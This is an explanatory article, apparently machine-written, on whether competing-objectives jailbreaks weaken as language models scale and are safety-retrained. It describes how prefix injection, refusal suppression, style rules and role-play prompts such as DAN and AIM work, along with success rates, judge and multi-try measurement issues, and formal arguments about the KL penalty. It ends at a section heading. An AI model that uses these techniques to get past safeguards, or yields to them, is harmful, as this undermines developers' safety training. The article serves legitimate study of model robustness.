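# Whether competing-objectives jailbreaks weaken as language models scale and are retrained

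## Jailbreaks, safety training and how attack success is measured

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chatbot give an answer its makers trained it to refuse. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and companies, academics and governments now use them to test a model's safety training.

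Many jailbreaks exploit a conflict between the goals a model is trained on. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called this conflict competing objectives and argued that making models larger would not remove it, because it comes from what developers train models to do. Attack results on successive models are evidence about that prediction, but a success rate means little unless the reader knows how the model learned to refuse, who judged its answers and how many tries the attacker had.

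### How a chatbot learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer takes passages from an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, cuts them off partway and adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not necessarily do what a user asks.

Developers then train the model to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3, in a project that became the template for ChatGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked alternative answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which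 answer people would prefer. In the last step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and an algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable.

Safety training, the third stage, uses much the same methods with different data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that some crowdworkers at Anthropic picked the most helpful answer, while others tried to provoke harmful answers and ranked the worst. An AI can also supply the preferences by comparing answers against written principles, which is called constitutional AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists this method alongside human feedback and training models to imitate example refusals.

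These stages can overlap, since the same round of preference training often covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. A detailed answer to a dangerous question scores high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, so training has to balance the two for such requests. Peláez-González and colleagues locate competing objectives in this overlap.

### Two explanations for jailbreaks

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes and illustrated both with a mild request: what tools does one need to cut down a stop sign?

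Competing objectives arise when a prompt forces the model to choose between giving the forbidden answer and producing a response that pretraining and instruction training both penalise heavily. GPT-4 refused when asked only what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign, but when the prompt also told it to open with an enthusiastic agreement, it did so and then answered.

The other cause is mismatched generalization, in which the model can handle a kind of input that its safety training did not cover. Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign question in English but answered it when it was encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. The model had probably learned Base64 during pretraining, while the safety data probably contained nothing so unusual. No instruction competes with refusal in this case, and broader safety data could in principle close the gap.

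Both terms are still in use. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses them to classify manual jailbreaks in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from them. Their meaning has drifted a little, however. The 2026 paper describes competing objectives as a conflict between "be helpful" and "be safe", and counts a claimed educational purpose as an example. A false claim like this makes the request look more acceptable, whereas an order to begin the reply with certain words leaves the request unchanged and makes refusing awkward. Progress against one of these tactics may therefore not carry over to the other.

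Peláez-González and colleagues add a third cause, lack of robustness. When the safety data covers a topic too little, small changes to the prompt can make the model answer. All three causes look the same from outside, because in each case the model answers when it should have refused. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, since OpenAI and Anthropic keep the workings of their models private.

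### Attacks built on the conflict

Prefix injection tells the model to begin its answer with agreeable words. The model tends to comply because this request is harmless in itself, and instruction training penalises refusing harmless requests. Once the model has written those words, its pretraining makes a refusal less likely, since a promise to help rarely leads straight into a refusal in ordinary text.

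To test whether the agreeable wording mattered, Wei and colleagues replaced it with a neutral greeting. Of 32 harmful requests drawn from the companies' own safety testing, GPT-4 answered 7 with the original attack and 2 with the neutral greeting. This fits the competing-objectives explanation, but a difference of five requests is weak evidence.

Refusal suppression gives the model style rules that forbid apologies, disclaimers and words common in refusals. It works mainly through instruction following, because obeying the rules makes the usual openings of a refusal less probable. Once the answer has begun, pretraining favours continuing it over abruptly reversing. The attack succeeded on 8 of the 32 requests and on none when the researchers inverted the rules, which is a more convincing contrast.

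Style constraints, which Wei and colleagues call style injection, work less directly. For instance, a prompt might forbid long words. Models learn to refuse in a professional register, so they are unlikely to write a refusal in very simple language. Obeying the style rule therefore makes them less likely to refuse.

Role-play attacks tell the model to answer as a character without rules. The best known are DAN ("Do Anything Now") and AIM ("Always Intelligent and Machiavellian"). They describe the character's behaviour in detail, so that following the instructions conflicts with refusing. DAN also asks for replies that open with the character's name, as in a script, so that pretraining favours a continuation in the character's voice. AIM worked on 24 of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Claude v1.3 refused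 even a harmless control request placed in the AIM prompt.

These results date from spring 2023, on models that their makers have long since replaced, but they are useful for seeing how the attacks work. They also show that attacks can be hard to classify. The strongest single attack on GPT-4, which succeeded on 30 of the 32 requests, combined prefix injection, refusal suppression and style rules with Base64 encoding, so its success cannot be attributed to competing objectives alone.

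### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful, on-topic answer under a given attack. For example, refusal suppression succeeded on 8 of 32 requests to GPT-4, a rate of 25%. The judge is the person or model that decides which answers qualify. Wei and colleagues read the answers themselves and sorted them into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, counting only the on-topic answers as successes. They did not grade accuracy. Other judges apply other standards, and the choice of judge can greatly change the measured rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports one attack that scored 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another.

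The attacks themselves can be fixed or adaptive. A fixed attack is a prompt that testers use unchanged on every model. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker rewrites or chooses in response to the model under test. The simplest adaptive attacker has a list of known attacks and tries them until something works, which can lead to a much higher figure than any item on the list achieves. Suppose there are eight harmful requests and four attacks:

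| Attack | Requests it works on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 25% |
| B | 3 and 4 | 25% |
| C | 5 and 6 | 25% |
| D | 7 and 8 | 25% |
| Any of the four | 1 to 8 | 100% |

The combined rate depends on how much the attacks overlap. If all four worked only on requests 1 and 2, it would stay at 25%. If each had an independent one-in-four chance on every request, the expected combined rate would be 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, and with 28 such attacks it would exceed 99.9%. Wei and colleagues counted a request as jailbroken if any of 28 attacks succeeded, and reached 100% on both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The GPT-4 result is less impressive than it sounds, because the best single attack had failed on only two requests.

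Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much attacks overlap in practice. They had one model write jailbreaks for the small open model Mistral-7B, using three persuasion strategies. In a single round, the strategies succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one succeeded on 48%, compared with the 49% expected if the strategies succeeded independently. After three rounds of rewriting, the individual rates were 53%, 55% and 69%, and the combined rate was 88%, compared with an expected 93%. So some requests seem to resist all three strategies, but far fewer than resist any one of them.

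An attacker can also send the same prompt repeatedly, because chatbots normally choose tokens partly at random. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula to criticize a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack had 392 chances to succeed on each request, while the second had one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try becomes 98%. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, 50 times each at a setting that makes its answers very random. Without any jailbreak, 83% of the requests got at least one answer that the judge counted as a success. That figure overstates the risk, since some of the requests (tips for using adult dating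 apps, for example) were hardly harmful. Still, comparing one model's success rate over many attempts with another's single-attempt rate reveals very little about which is easier to jailbreak.

### Scale, safety retraining and external filters

If the success rate falls from one model to the next while the requests, the attack, the judge and the number of tries stay the same, then scale, safety retraining or external filters may have changed. Scale means the size of the model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Safety retraining covers any change to the safety data, the rewards or the training method. External filters are separate classifiers that check prompts or answers and can block them without any change to the model.

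Filters and retraining can each have a large effect alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic project, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters against jailbreaks for chemical-weapons information. The system refused 14% of the attempts without the filters and over 95% with them. The evidence for retraining is suggestive and comes from outside jailbreaking. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion, because the smaller model had learned from human feedback.

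Scale, training and safeguards tend to change together between commercial releases. For example, OpenAI credits new safety training techniques with making GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, significantly more robust to jailbreaks than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* also lists improvements to pretraining and reinforcement learning. OpenAI also says that with each launch since February it has strengthened its safeguards against cyber abuse, including the classifiers around the model. A lower attack success rate on Astra would therefore not show how much of the improvement came from scale.

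The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced the same difficulty with a different measure, the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which is one attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second took more than 7 hours, after companies had added both safety training and monitoring. Scale looks like the weaker explanation. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a test of general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), though capability is only a proxy for scale and the models also differed in their safety training. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies describes a single model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes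 on other harmful requests. Scale cannot explain a gap within one model, and Davies attributes it to targeted investment by the company.

Developers collect known jailbreaks and train against them, and OpenAI checks that Astra resists those found in earlier rounds of testing. A fixed, well-known prompt can therefore stop working because the new model has learned to recognise it, even though the underlying conflict between objectives remains. In an early example, Claude v1.3 blocked every role-play attack in the 2023 tests, but at least one other attack succeeded on each of the 32 requests.

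The judge's errors can also create an apparent change in attack success. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two models each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. If the judge catches 90% of one model's harmful answers but wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 60%. If the corresponding figures for the other model are 76% and 16%, the measured rate is 46%. An earlier study found this kind of uneven error in practice, with judges often mistaking a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely making that mistake with other models.

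Developers can isolate the effect of filters more easily than that of scale or retraining, because they can switch the filters off and rerun the same attacks. Outsiders who test a commercial chatbot usually get the model and its filters together. Researchers need models of several sizes with the same safety training to isolate scale, and two versions of the same model at the same size to isolate retraining.

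## The argument that scale cannot remove the conflict

Wei and colleagues argued that the root cause of competing-objectives jailbreaks is probably the training objective, the quantity that training maximises, rather than the dataset or the size of the model. Their example was the objective behind InstructGPT, the models OpenAI made from GPT-3 with human feedback, since GPT-4 builds on the same method. This objective rewards answers that people prefer, but two of its terms tie the model to its earlier training, so safety has to compete with pretraining even during safety training.

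They added that the attack principles that worked on GPT-3 also worked on GPT-4, although some prompts needed changes. They thought a full fix might require developers to stop pretraining a model first and adjusting it afterwards, and instead build in human values from pretraining onward.

The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is weak evidence for this argument because OpenAI changed the safety training as well as the size. That the attacks still worked in 2023 shows only that both changes together were not enough to stop them. The argument depends mostly on what the training objective does.

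### The InstructGPT objective

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI adjusted InstructGPT to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(t) ]

x is a prompt, y is the model's answer to it, and t is a passage of pretraining text. E is an average, taken over prompts and answers in the first part of the formula and over passages in the second. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y after prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, which is GPT-3 after training to imitate the contractors' answers. r(x, y) is the reward model's score. OpenAI chose β and γ, which set the strength of the two ties to earlier training.

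The term with β is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If training makes an answer ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, the penalty subtracts β log 10, or about 2.3β, from the reward for that answer. The term with γ rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. OpenAI added it because training on human feedback had lowered scores on public language benchmarks.

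Developers have good reasons to keep the KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without it the best strategy is to put all the probability on whichever answer scores highest. This is true even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, and in practice dropping the penalty makes text repetitive and less fluent. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) adds that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate.

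The pretraining term conflicts with safety less directly. It scores the model on ordinary text, not on conversations with users, so a model that can tell the two apart could in principle predict web pages well and still refuse harmful requests in a chat. A larger model might do this better.

The reward itself also contains a conflict, which Wei and colleagues' paragraph on scaling leaves out. OpenAI prioritised helpfulness to the user when training InstructGPT, even for potentially harmful requests, and prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. Developers of later chatbots added data that rewards refusal. But if the reward also favours following harmless instructions, such as an order to open with certain words, it can still favour the first step of a prefix injection. Developers can change the balance between refusal and instruction-following without changing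 either of the terms that Wei and colleagues named.

### The best possible result under a KL penalty

Without the pretraining term, it is easy to work out the best model that training could produce. For each prompt x, define a new distribution over answers:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is simply the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

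r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Putting this in place of the reward in the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

β log Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ π* )

Training cannot change Z(x). The divergence KL( π ‖ π* ) is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π*. The best model therefore gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

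The result is standard. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a similar proof, and *Direct Preference Optimization* turns the formula into a training method that needs no separate reward model. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On that reading, a prefix injection attacks the prior by changing the context so that a refusal is very improbable before the reward is taken into account.

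Suppose that every refusal of a certain request earns one reward, every harmful answer earns a lower one, and the model does nothing else. Dividing the two probabilities removes Z(x):

odds of refusal = reference odds of refusal × exp( reward gap / β )

The odds are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of answering, and the reward gap is the reward for refusing minus the reward for answering.

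Model size does not appear in this formula. Scale can still matter indirectly, by changing how probable a refusal is under the reference model, how well the reward model scores unusual prompts, or how close training gets to the optimum. The derivation does not determine the direction of any of these effects. A developer can, however, change the reward gap and β through safety retraining.

### A worked example

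Suppose a reference model refuses a plain harmful request with probability 0.2, but refuses with probability 0.001 after an injected prefix. Its odds of refusal are then 0.25 (0.2/0.8) for the plain request and about 0.001 with the prefix.

With a reward gap of 8β, training multiplies both odds by e⁸, or about 2,981. The odds become 745 to 1 for the plain request but only about 3 to 1 under attack. A gap of 12β multiplies both by about 163,000.

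| Prompt | Reference model refuses | After training, gap of 8β | After training, gap of 12β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 20% | 99.9% | 99.998% |
| Same request with injected prefix | 0.1% | 75% | 99.4% |

With the smaller gap, a developer who tested only plain requests would see an almost perfect record, even though one attack in four succeeded. This is the conflict that Wei and colleagues describe, and the KL penalty produces it.

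But a larger reward gap largely overcomes the attack. The prefix cut the reference odds of refusal by a factor of about 250, and the natural logarithm of 250 is about 5.5, so the developer needs an extra 5.5β of reward to restore the same refusal rate. If a much stronger prefix left the reference model refusing once in a million times, reaching 99.9% would require a gap of about 21β. The conflict increases the gap needed for refusal, but that gap grows with the logarithm of the attack's strength and remains achievable.

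A refusal rate of 99.4% may still be too low. If an attacker can send the prompt 100 times and each try is independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 45%.

The example also assumes that the learned reward gap is as large on the attacked prompt as on a plain request. Suppose the gap is 12β on plain requests but only 6β once the prefix is added, because the reward model has seen few such prompts. The trained model would then refuse about 29% of the time. Reducing β doesn't simply fix this, because it also amplifies the effect of errors in the reward. An error that shrinks the gap by 2β divides the odds of refusal by about 7, and if the developer halves β, the same error divides them by about 55. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the loss from training on an imperfect reward grows exponentially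 with the size of the error and with 1/β.

Real training also falls short of the formula. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward obtainable for a given departure from the reference model. On a safety task and a summarization task, three widely used training algorithms stayed well below that limit. Generating many answers and keeping the best-scoring one came close to it, but that requires extra computation for every reply. So poor optimization could cause some of a trained model's weakness, and better algorithms might reduce that part without any change to the objective.

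The KL penalty may not be the main thing keeping a model near its starting point. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. Removing the penalty but still stopping early would leave much of the conflict in place. This supports Wei and colleagues' broader point about the tie to pretraining, but weakens the case for blaming the penalty itself.

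### Three readings of the claim

Wei and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract, they oppose the idea that scaling *alone* can solve the problem. When they discuss GPT-3 and GPT-4, they focus on attack principles that outlast particular prompts. Elsewhere they suggest that jailbreaks may be inherent to existing safety training, and in the conclusion they write of current methods that "even their idealized execution still leads to exploitable vulnerabilities". These are different claims, and attack results on later models could support one while refuting another.

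| Reading | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale alone guarantees nothing | With safety training held fixed, larger models are not reliably harder to jailbreak | A steady fall in attack success with size across several families of models |
| The attack principles survive, though prompts must change | Old prompts stop working, but rewritten ones that use the same conflict succeed on new models | Persistent attackers fail with every version of prefix injection, refusal suppression and role-play |
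| No retraining within pretrain-then-finetune can succeed | Every such model keeps a practical jailbreak, whatever its safety data and rewards | A model trained this way resists long adaptive attacks without external filters or heavy over-refusal |

The derivation supports the claim that scale alone does not guarantee that jailbreaks will weaken, because no term in the formula forces attack success down as a model grows. This claim would hold even if safety retraining eliminated jailbreaks.

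Whether the attack principles keep working is an empirical question. In the formula, the answer depends on whether developers enlarge the reward gap faster than attackers find contexts in which refusal is unlikely. Testing this requires adaptive attacks and a record of which principle each successful prompt used, because an attack that works by translating the request into a rare language is little evidence about competing objectives.

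The claim that no retraining can succeed is much harder to defend, and it depends on what success means. If success means that a harmful answer has a probability of exactly zero, the formula supports the claim for any finite reward, because the exponential function is never zero. But the formula doesn't rule out making harmful answers rare enough that attacks become impractical. Ideally executed, this kind of training produces π*, which in the example refuses 99.4% of the time under attack.

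Even the zero-probability version of the argument does not apply to all finetuning. Korbak and colleagues describe a different target, in which unacceptable outputs get probability zero and all others keep their original relative probabilities. A developer would still need a way to identify every unacceptable output and a training method that came close to the target on every prompt. These are serious obstacles, but they are problems of accuracy and generalization more than of conflict between objectives.

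The one good argument left for the pessimistic reading is that a developer has to set the reward before seeing the attack, while an attacker can keep searching for prompts that make refusal less and less probable under the reference model. If that probability has no lower limit, no single reward gap is large enough to keep refusal likely on every prompt.

### Proofs that jailbreaks are unavoidable

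In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove a formal version of that argument. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved. The bad source has weight α before any prompt, and safety training makes α small. Each sentence gets a behaviour score between −1 and +1.

The argument's main assumption is that the two sources remain distinguishable. However long the text already is, a new sentence from the bad source must, on average, be more probable under that source than under the good one by at least a fixed amount d (β in the paper) on a logarithmic scale. The bad source must also stay bad after every possible prompt.

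An attacker who writes in the style of the bad source then supplies evidence that the bad source is producing the text. Each sentence multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly eᵈ. The theorem states that some prompt of length

(1/d) × ( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 )

sentences brings the model's average behaviour score to within ε of the bad source's level, or below it. Suppose α is about one in 500 million and d is 5, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. The two sources reach even odds after four sentences. Making α a thousand times smaller would cost the attacker fewer than two more.

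Other precautions lengthen the attack but don't prevent it. A protective instruction placed before the user's text raises the required attack length in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to write more. Choosing the best of n answers adds only log n inside the bracket.

Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, now an old model. They could not extract a bad source from it, so they finetuned a copy to express a bad trait and used the copy's sentences as prompts. The original model lost its good behaviour after about three sentences, close to what their estimates implied, and a protective instruction delayed this by about one sentence. Distinguishability was about five times as high as in the model without human-feedback training. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour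 rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

These tests covered traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, not dangerous instructions. The theorem concerns only the next sentence the model writes, and only behaviour with a probability above zero. It allows prompts of any length, although a real model can read only a limited amount of text. It also assumes that the model treats the user's words as evidence about which source is writing. The InstructGPT objective rewards a model for how it answers a prompt, so training could in principle teach it to refuse when given a page of hostile text. A model that did this consistently would not fit the theorem's assumptions.

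A successful prompt may also exist but be very hard to find. In the comments on the forum essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, one person first took the theorem to show that a prompt can make any possible behaviour almost certain, then withdrew the claim after rereading the paper. Another replied that every encrypted system can be opened with the right password, but remains secure because the password is too hard to find. This seems right as a reply to the strongest claims based on the theorem, but Wolf and colleagues did build short, working prompts for the model they tested.

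In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument, and they blame the KL penalty directly. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as the dangerous thing the user wants to make, and a query, the wording around it. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, that harmful answers remain possible after safety training, and that an attacker can move the model's output probabilities a limited distance by changing the query. A jailbreak succeeds when the total probability of harmful answers passes a small threshold.

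Their theorem puts the chance that such an attacker can find a jailbreak at no less than

1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ)

Φ is a number between 0 and 1 that approaches 1 as the attacker gets stronger or as harmful answers make up a larger share of possible answers. γₛ measures how tightly safety training has concentrated models in the region of outputs that the attacker cannot push over the threshold. Suppose 1 − Φ is one in a million. If γₛ is 100, the chance of a jailbreak is at least 99.99%, but if γₛ is a million, the theorem's lower bound is zero. Safety training is meant to produce this concentration, so under the theorem jailbreaks are unavoidable unless the training works very well.

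The more useful part of the paper is its proposed repair. Su and colleagues call the KL penalty "exactly the problem", because any harmful answer the reference model can give stays possible in the trained one. They keep the penalty but change what it compares. For harmful prompts, they compute the reference probabilities after adding a preface that asks for an ethical response. The trained model still sees the original prompt. The new optimum is

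π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x_safe) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where x_safe is the prompt with the preface. This raises the reference odds of refusal and leaves the reward alone. In the worked example, if the preface raised the reference model's refusal rate under attack from 0.1% to 5%, a gap of 8β would give 99.4% refusal, as much as a gap of 12β gave before.

Su and colleagues tried this on an open model, using a variant of direct preference optimization. They measured attack success on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. The figures are averages over plain requests and ten kinds of attack.

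| Model | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44.47% | 40.09% |
| Ordinary preference training | 42.00% | 28.40% |
| Altered KL term | 36.95% | 20.89% |

On HarmBench, the altered term lowered the rate by about 7.5 percentage points, three times as much as ordinary preference training did. For human-written jailbreaks, the closest of these attacks to DAN and AIM, the rate fell from 37.15% to 31.05%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored out of ten, fell from 6.8 to 6.6.

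This is some evidence that the reference model matters, but the effect is modest and depends on the preface. The table shows the best of the four prefaces. The worst left HarmBench almost unchanged at 41.90% and made AdvBench slightly worse, at 28.98%. When the researchers added the prefaces to harmless prompts too, three of the four versions did worse on HarmBench than ordinary training. So the gain seems to come from treating harmful requests differently rather than from a general push toward caution.

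These are 2024 results on a model that was far from robust to begin with, and more than a third of attacks still succeeded. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that, if certain functions describing the model are perfectly smooth (analytic), no single setting of its parameters can meet two different exact requirements, one on harmful inputs and one on benign inputs. The proof uses the fact that two analytic functions that agree throughout one region must agree everywhere connected to it. This only rules out meeting both requirements exactly. A curve this smooth cannot equal 1 along one stretch and 0 along another, but it can come within a millionth of both, and a chatbot that close to its requirements would be very safe.

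None of these proofs depends on the size of the model. They give reason to doubt that scale can guarantee protection against jailbreaks, but they leave open whether retraining can make jailbreaks rare or difficult.

### Failures of generalization as a rival explanation

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* explains the same attacks without any conflict in the objective. Human raters don't mark a recipe for nerve gas as a good response, so the training signal is correct in clear cases. On this view, the attacks work because the model learns narrow habits of refusing prompts like those in its training data, rather than the general rule against helping people cause serious harm. The essay lists DAN, translation, unusual encodings and rewriting a request in the past tense as examples of the same failure. Competing objectives would then be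 one more kind of mismatched generalization.

The claim about the training signal is too simple for InstructGPT, which was trained to prioritize helpfulness even on potentially harmful requests. It is more plausible for later models trained with dedicated safety data. The explanation also fits a weakness in the derivation above. The objective averages over the training prompts, so if an attack prompt resembles none of them, neither the reward nor the KL penalty ever applied to it, and the model's response depends on how its training generalizes.

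Commenters on the essay proposed two further explanations. One is that DAN and similar prompts change which character the model is playing, while the usual assistant character stays as well behaved as before. The other is that some jailbreaks deceive the assistant. If a user really had learned a recipe from a grandmother's lullaby, repeating it would do little harm, so the assistant's mistake is believing the story. Neither explanation covers every jailbreak. An order to avoid apologies doesn't obviously involve a false story, and strings of apparent gibberish can work without persuading the assistant of anything.

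A single attack can exploit both competing objectives and poor generalization. The conflict between objectives lowers the odds of refusal under the reference model, and poor generalization shrinks the reward gap that should compensate. To separate the two effects, researchers need access to a model's reference version, reward model and training data. Wei and colleagues called for open replications of safety-trained models to make such detailed study possible.

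With such a model, a researcher could measure the reference odds of refusal and the reward gap on the attacked prompts, and calculate how often the trained model should refuse. If the gap is large and the model still answers, the objective favoured refusal and training failed to carry that preference over to the attacked prompts. If the gap is too small to offset the prefix, the researcher would need to check why. A reward model that scores the harmful answer highly because it followed the formatting instructions suggests competing objectives, whereas one that scores any unfamiliar wording erratically suggests a failure of generalization. Training algorithms fall short of the optimum even on familiar prompts, so the researcher would also have to compare the shortfall on attacked prompts with the shortfall on plain ones.

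Changing the training is a more direct test. Suppose a developer adds refusals of varied prefix injections to the training data, leaves β and the rest of the objective unchanged, and then tests the model on unfamiliar kinds of prefix. If the attacks worked because the training data didn't cover them, the new prefixes should also succeed less often, and the model should follow harmless style instructions almost as readily as before. If the attacks worked because the objectives compete, the developer should have to accept either that some attacks still succeed or that the model follows such instructions less readily.

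A third experiment would hold the data fixed and train several copies with different penalty strengths β. Under the formula, the logarithm of the refusal odds rises in proportion to 1/β, so attack success should change sharply with β wherever the reward favours refusal. It should also vary across prefixes with the reference model's odds. Wei and colleagues' comparison of an agreeable opening with a neutral greeting is weak evidence for this. If success instead depended mainly on how unfamiliar the wording was, and hardly at all on β or the reference odds, poor generalization would be the better explanation.

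## Attack success in 2023, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and between updates

In 2023 several research teams ran the same jailbreaks on successive OpenAI models, which makes that year the baseline for measuring any later decline. The success rates are now only of historical interest because none of these models is current. None of the comparisons separates the effects of scale from those of safety retraining, and outsiders could not see what OpenAI changed between dated versions of the same model.

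### Three models in spring 2023

Wei and colleagues tested 29 attack prompts and a control with no attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 between April 26 and May 6, 2023. They used 32 harmful requests, 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's own attempts to provoke harmful answers. They set each model to always pick the most probable token.

The table covers the attacks that rely on competing objectives and use no encoding. Developer Mode and Evil Confidant are role-play attacks that, like AIM, were popular on Jailbreak Chat, a website where users shared and rated jailbreaks.

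| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 28% | 22% | 0% |
| Prefix injection with a neutral greeting | 3% | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 28% | 25% | 16% |
| Refusal suppression with the rules inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Style rules: short, simple words | 69% | 22% | 25% |
| Style rules: a data format | 28% | 34% | 9% |
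| AIM | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Developer Mode | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Developer Mode with a rant first | 97% | 50% | 9% |
| Evil Confidant | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Any of 28 attacks, including encoded ones | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 32 requests, each one accounts for about three percentage points of the success rate. Prefix injection and refusal suppression hardly changed from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, with the first falling from nine successful requests to seven and the second from nine to eight. The average success rate of the role-play attacks fell much more, from 84% to 45%.

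One possible reason is that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 against role-play prompts then in circulation. The four role-play prompts tested came from the top of Jailbreak Chat's rankings in April 2023, whereas the researchers wrote the prefix and refusal-suppression prompts themselves. But the role-play attacks also started with much higher success rates, which left more room for a drop, and four prompts are too few to establish the cause.

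A fix can stop a jailbreak that comes from the user without reliably stopping the same jailbreak in the system prompt, where a developer tells the model how to behave. GPT-4 refused all 32 requests when a user told it to play the Evil Confidant character. When the researchers put the same instructions in the system prompt, which carries more authority than a user's message, GPT-4 answered 53% of the requests.

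The altered versions of the two simplest attacks test the proposed mechanism. Prefix injection with the agreeable wording worked on nine requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and seven on GPT-4. With the neutral greeting, it worked on one and two, so the gap was clearer on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Prefix injection never worked on Claude v1.3, which makes the greeting comparison uninformative there. Inverting the rules of refusal suppression cut its successes from nine, eight and five to zero on all three models, so the content of the rules mattered in both companies' models.

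The 100% in the last row comes from different attacks on different models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, AIM alone succeeded on 31 of the 32 requests. On Claude v1.3, the attacks in the table succeeded only 19 times in total, so other attacks, such as encoding the request or hiding it among unrelated tasks, must have succeeded on at least 13 requests. The strongest single attack on Claude v1.3 succeeded on 84% of the requests. Like the strongest attack on GPT-4, it included Base64, which GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read, so its success rate doesn't isolate the effect of competing objectives.

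Wei and colleagues tried their three strongest attacks on 317 new requests to check that they had not tuned the attacks to the original 32. GPT-4 had written the new requests, and both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused them when asked directly. AIM, the only one of the three that did not use encoding, worked on 86% of the new requests with GPT-4 and again on none with Claude v1.3.

### Two larger tests that disagreed

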